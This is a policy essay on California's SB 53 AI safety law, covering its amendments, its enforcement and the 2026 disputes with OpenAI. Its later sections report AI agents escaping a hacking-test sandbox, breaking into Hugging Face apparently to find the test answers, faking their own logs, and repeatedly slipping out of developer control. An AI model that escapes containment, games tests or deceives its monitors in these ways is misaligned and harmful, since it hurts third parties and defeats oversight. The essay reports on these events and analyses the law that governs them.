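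SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This exception doesn't excuse a company that breaks its framework. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation when a company breaks its framework, makes a false statement, or fails to provide a required document or report an incident. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it for breaching their duties.

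In SB 53's findings, the legislature declared that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law does not make this a duty. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, including the duty of reasonable care, so people harmed by a model can still sue for negligence, and a weak framework might help their case.

### What the amendments removed

The bill was stronger in the summer of 2025. According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, amendments made since the committee approved the bill in July had narrowed it in these ways, among others:

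- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took away the Attorney General's power to update which developers the law covers.
- They limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
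- They added the good-faith exception for false statements.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left outside testers unprotected.
- They made assessments of risk from in-house use confidential.

*SB 53* (2025), CalMatters' record of the bill's successive versions, shows that the audits would have tested whether a company had substantially complied with its own protocol. They would not have assessed whether the protocol was good enough. The final law also omits two less noticed requirements whose loss may have mattered more. Both were in amendments that Wiener accepted in July, which are described in the same Assembly committee's earlier analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Companies would have had to publish their reasoning for each decision to release a model, and to tell the state when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds. Publishing the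 reasoning would have forced companies to publicly defend the risks they took, though it would not have limited those risks.

Some of the changes strengthened the bill. The July draft required companies to "write, implement" and publish a protocol, and the final law also requires them to "comply with" it. The final law gives some reporting duties to developers below the revenue threshold, whom the July draft did not cover.

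### A promise to be no worse than rivals

Suppose a company's framework says it will release a model as long as the model adds no more risk than rivals' models do. The company's testers find that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and that a rival's model already can.

Under SB 1047, a court could have found this framework inadequate even though it matched what other developers did. The court could have asked whether an affordable safeguard would have reduced the danger, and whether the remaining risk was unreasonable even though a rival had taken it too.

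Under SB 53, the company has to assess the danger and publish a summary. It can't dismiss the risk by pointing out that the rival's model provides the same information, because the exception for publicly available information doesn't cover information available only from other AI models of this kind. But once it has made the comparison and published the results, it may release the model. The Attorney General would have a case if the company skipped the comparison, misrepresented it or released a model riskier than its rivals'.

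| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for safeguards | Reasonable care | The company's own framework |
| Ban on dangerous releases | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
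| Fines before any harm | Only for an imminent threat | Yes |

SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047 in one respect, because it lets California fine a company for breaking its own safety framework even if the violation caused no harm and posed no imminent threat.

There is a serious argument for the company's clause. If the company holds its model back, an attacker can use the rival's, so the public gains little and the more careful company loses customers. This argument is strongest for misuse, where an attacker needs only one model. It is weak for accidents, such as a model escaping control, because each model adds a separate chance of disaster. Suppose five companies each run a model with a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of causing such an accident, for a combined chance of about 1 in 400. A sixth company then releases a model with a 1 in 500 chance. If the other five have adopted the clause, they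 may raise their own risk to match without breaking their commitments. If all five do, the combined chance rises to about 1 in 83.

### Who supported SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and its main argument concerned competition between AI developers. It told legislators that without the law, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The law makes it harder for a company to cut back in secret but doesn't stop it from doing so openly. Anthropic had raised a similar concern in 2024, when it warned that requiring only publication would let companies declare weak practices.

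*Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the trade group Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 53, warning of duplicate reporting and slower innovation. But some opponents of SB 1047 liked SB 53, including Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. They wanted at least 60 days to fix violations before any penalty and objected to a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error", though $1 million is the maximum and the law ties the fine to the severity of the violation. They made a stronger point when they quoted the California Report's warning against thresholds based on company size, because a small company with a very dangerous model doesn't have to write a framework.

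Most safety groups that took a public position backed the bill, and Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. In a letter reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Secure AI Project and its allies called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They meant this as reassurance, but it also describes the law's main weakness. Making voluntary promises legally binding is useful if companies might abandon them, but does little if the promises were too weak to begin with.

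In July, the Assembly committee compared companies assessing themselves to students grading their own exams and called independent audits essential. By September, SB 53 no longer required these audits, and the committee described the bill's enforcement as "much more lenient" than SB 1047's.

### Federal preemption

Many companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws (preemption) to avoid rules that differ from state to state. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. Lawmakers voted to remove it, but Senator Ted Cruz promised to revive it, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed penalizing states that regulate AI.

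Federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. Tran calls this "cooperative AI federalism" and says it covers the state's requirements generally, but the statute limits it to incident reporting. A federal rule could therefore replace California's reporting system and leave the duty to follow a framework in place. More would be lost if Congress overrode state laws without setting its own standard, because companies' frameworks would then be voluntary again.

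### New York and Illinois

New York nearly adopted the standard that California had dropped. In June 2025, its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a comparison of the two states' bills, calls this strict liability, although a reasonableness test is closer to negligence. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

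Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite dropped the ban and lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

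Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, but included the outside audits that California had removed. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A compliance audit could catch a company that never made the comparison with rivals' models that its framework promised, but it would not catch one that made the comparison honestly and found every model equally dangerous.

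## Has SB 53 held companies to their published frameworks?

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute was over what OpenAI's framework meant. In July, OpenAI lost control of AI agents that attacked another company, and state officials said the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

### An ambiguous promise

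OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

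OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

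Even on OpenAI's reading, the answer depended on the model's long-range autonomy, for which the company had no definitive test. It relied instead on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, a court could have asked whether it was careless to release the model on such uncertain evidence, whereas under SB 53 it would ask only whether the framework required better evidence.

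Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a company may benefit from writing vaguely. But OpenAI could also have easily avoided the alleged violation, because SB 53 allowed it to change its framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

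The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Nolan reported, and no ruling on the clause has become public since.

### Loosening the rules because others are racing

A company that finds its framework too strict can also rewrite it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

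OpenAI's clause is stricter than a promise to be no worse than rivals. If every developer adopted and obeyed it, none could lower its safeguards below another's, and only a company without the clause could give the others grounds to weaken theirs. Under SB 53, the state could fine OpenAI for breaking the clause's conditions, for example by lowering its safeguards without announcing it. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has risen. The clause also sets no fixed minimum. If a rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could keep only slightly better ones, provided it judged that this added little to the overall risk.

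Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The third version, released that month, separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what others do from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but no company has to follow the stronger recommendations.

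SB 53 may not even have applied to the revision. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore put its most demanding promises in a document other than its legal framework. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk might still apply to such a document, but the duty to follow a framework probably would not.

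The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI developers on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported the finding in July. SB 53 allows this, but a company that loosens the framework the law requires must publish the change and its reasons.

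There is some evidence that frameworks can still restrain a company. In August OpenAI said that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached a critical threshold for cyber capability, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security. The company said its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The pause is hard to credit to SB 53 because it came within weeks of a public embarrassment that gave OpenAI plenty of other reasons to be careful.

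### The attack on Hugging Face

That embarrassment began when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally make them refuse switched off. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Around 700 agents took part, and the attack lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

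On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, covered the hearing. The law has four categories of critical safety incident:

- **Access to model weights.** This counts only if it leads to death or injury, and no one was hurt.
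- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** Nobody has reported losses anywhere near the law's thresholds.
- **Loss of control.** OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but this category also requires death or injury.
- **Deception of the developer.** This requires no injury, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

The first three categories clearly don't fit, but the fourth fits better than the state's answer suggests. An independent investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not appear to cover it, although KQED reported that it does. OpenAI could argue that the episode did not materially increase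 catastrophic risk, but that is hard to reconcile with hundreds of agents escaping and attacking a company on their own.

The investigators published their report in late August, after Snow had testified. In September, the emergency office still defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, raised a broader concern at the August hearing, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

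The investigation depended on OpenAI's permission. The company let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, examine only events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

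Wiener's view shifted over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but did not consider the work finished. By September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

He is probably right about reporting. SB 1047's reporting rule covered critical failures of controls that raised the risk of a disaster, even if nobody had been hurt. It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. The bill required companies to assess a model before using it in-house, but made an exception for evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. Its rules on security and written protocols applied from before training and had no such exception. But yearly audits would have started only in 2026, so an auditor might not have reached OpenAI by July.

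A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Calvin thought it would have let California start setting up mandatory audits. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto the bill, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna still wanted federal regulation, through an AI safety institute with authority over the training method he blamed for the incident. The country still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

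### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to strengthen it. OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development.

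Monitoring would be a significant change because the state would be choosing a precaution that every large developer had to take, whatever its framework said. But OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not agents taking over part of OpenAI's own systems, as the state alleges some did. It also would not clearly cover an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police.

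Darren Kimura, a technology executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, suggested that the request might also help OpenAI, since it can afford new safeguards more easily than its competitors can. That is a reason to look closely at the request's details. The concern is weaker for start-ups, which are exempt from SB 53's main duties, and OpenAI's largest rivals could also afford the monitoring.

### The state's lawsuit

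On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies.

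According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, and he alleges that it responded mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. No court has ruled on these allegations.

After the attack, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The admission would be damaging in a negligence case because it suggests that OpenAI knew of a precaution and did not take it.

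OpenAI said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer has found. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI added that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

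The lawsuit does not appear to rest mainly on SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance law, and its introduction does not mention SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which allows the state to sue over violations of other statutes. If the policies that OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its published framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53.

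The older laws have advantages for the state. A judge in this case could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides for fines. Bonta can also argue that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate without showing that the company had promised better ones. "Don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards," he said at his press conference. That standard is closer to SB 1047's requirement of reasonable care than to SB 53's requirement that companies follow their published frameworks.

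The fines could be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled, the total could be much larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

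### More evidence or a binding limit

A week before the lawsuit, the Carnegie Endowment published the fullest defense of SB 53's approach, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written by thirteen people led by Scott Singer. *Trust but Verify* argues that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the results, and government bodies check what they say. The writers call the law a "critical first step" and expect stronger ones to follow.

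Three people who worked on the California Report, which proposed SB 53's approach, have a stake in whether the law has held companies to their published frameworks. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the report, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, went to OpenAI, and Michael Chen moved to the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports. All three finished their work on the report before they moved.

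SB 53 aims to produce evidence, and its results over the year were mixed. The rules on frameworks helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because outsiders could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it said it had done. OpenAI had published both kinds of document before SB 53, but under the law a broken promise could also be a violation. The incident rules did much worse. The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face from the victim, from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and from researchers to whom OpenAI gave access. The figure of 80 incidents became public through the Attorney General's investigation. If the state's account is right, a company could lose control of its agents dozens of times without SB 53 requiring it to report any particular case, unless one met the deception test or hurt someone.

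The Carnegie writers acknowledge much of this. They want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, to strengthen outside evaluation, and to prepare for AI that automates AI research. Better reporting would give legislators more information, but they would still have to decide how much risk to allow. Until they did, developers would go on choosing that level for themselves.

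On November 12 four advocacy groups, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". It relies heavily on the companies' own statements, such as the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25 percent chance AI's future goes "really, really badly". Anthropic also told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which is a problem for proposals to make developers buy insurance.

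Amodei's figure is a personal estimate about AI as a whole, so it cannot show that a particular model is too dangerous to release. But it does illustrate a gap in SB 53, which would let a developer release a model it believed carried a substantial risk of catastrophe, as long as the framework it wrote permitted the release and it described the risk honestly. If the judge in the groups' lawsuit agreed to stop the companies, the judge would have to decide what would make it safe enough for them to resume, and neither SB 53 nor the California Report gives a figure for that.

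California legislators are considering several narrower fixes, two of which concern auditors. Under SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, an audit would be relevant to a developer's liability but not conclusive. SB 1047 treated the quality of a company's protocol in almost the same way, so SB 813 would move California back towards a reasonable care standard. AB 1405, which Bauer-Kahan introduced the same month, would in its original form have required auditors to register with the state. Registration would make audits more trustworthy without changing what developers have to achieve.

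In early December 2026, McNerney and Senator Josh Becker put forward bills on outside evaluators and on limits to self-improving AI. Both are only proposals. Requiring outside evaluators would provide the independent checks that SB 53 lost when legislators removed its audits. A limit on self-improving AI would go further than anything in SB 53, because companies would have to obey it regardless of what their own frameworks allowed or how fast their rivals were moving.
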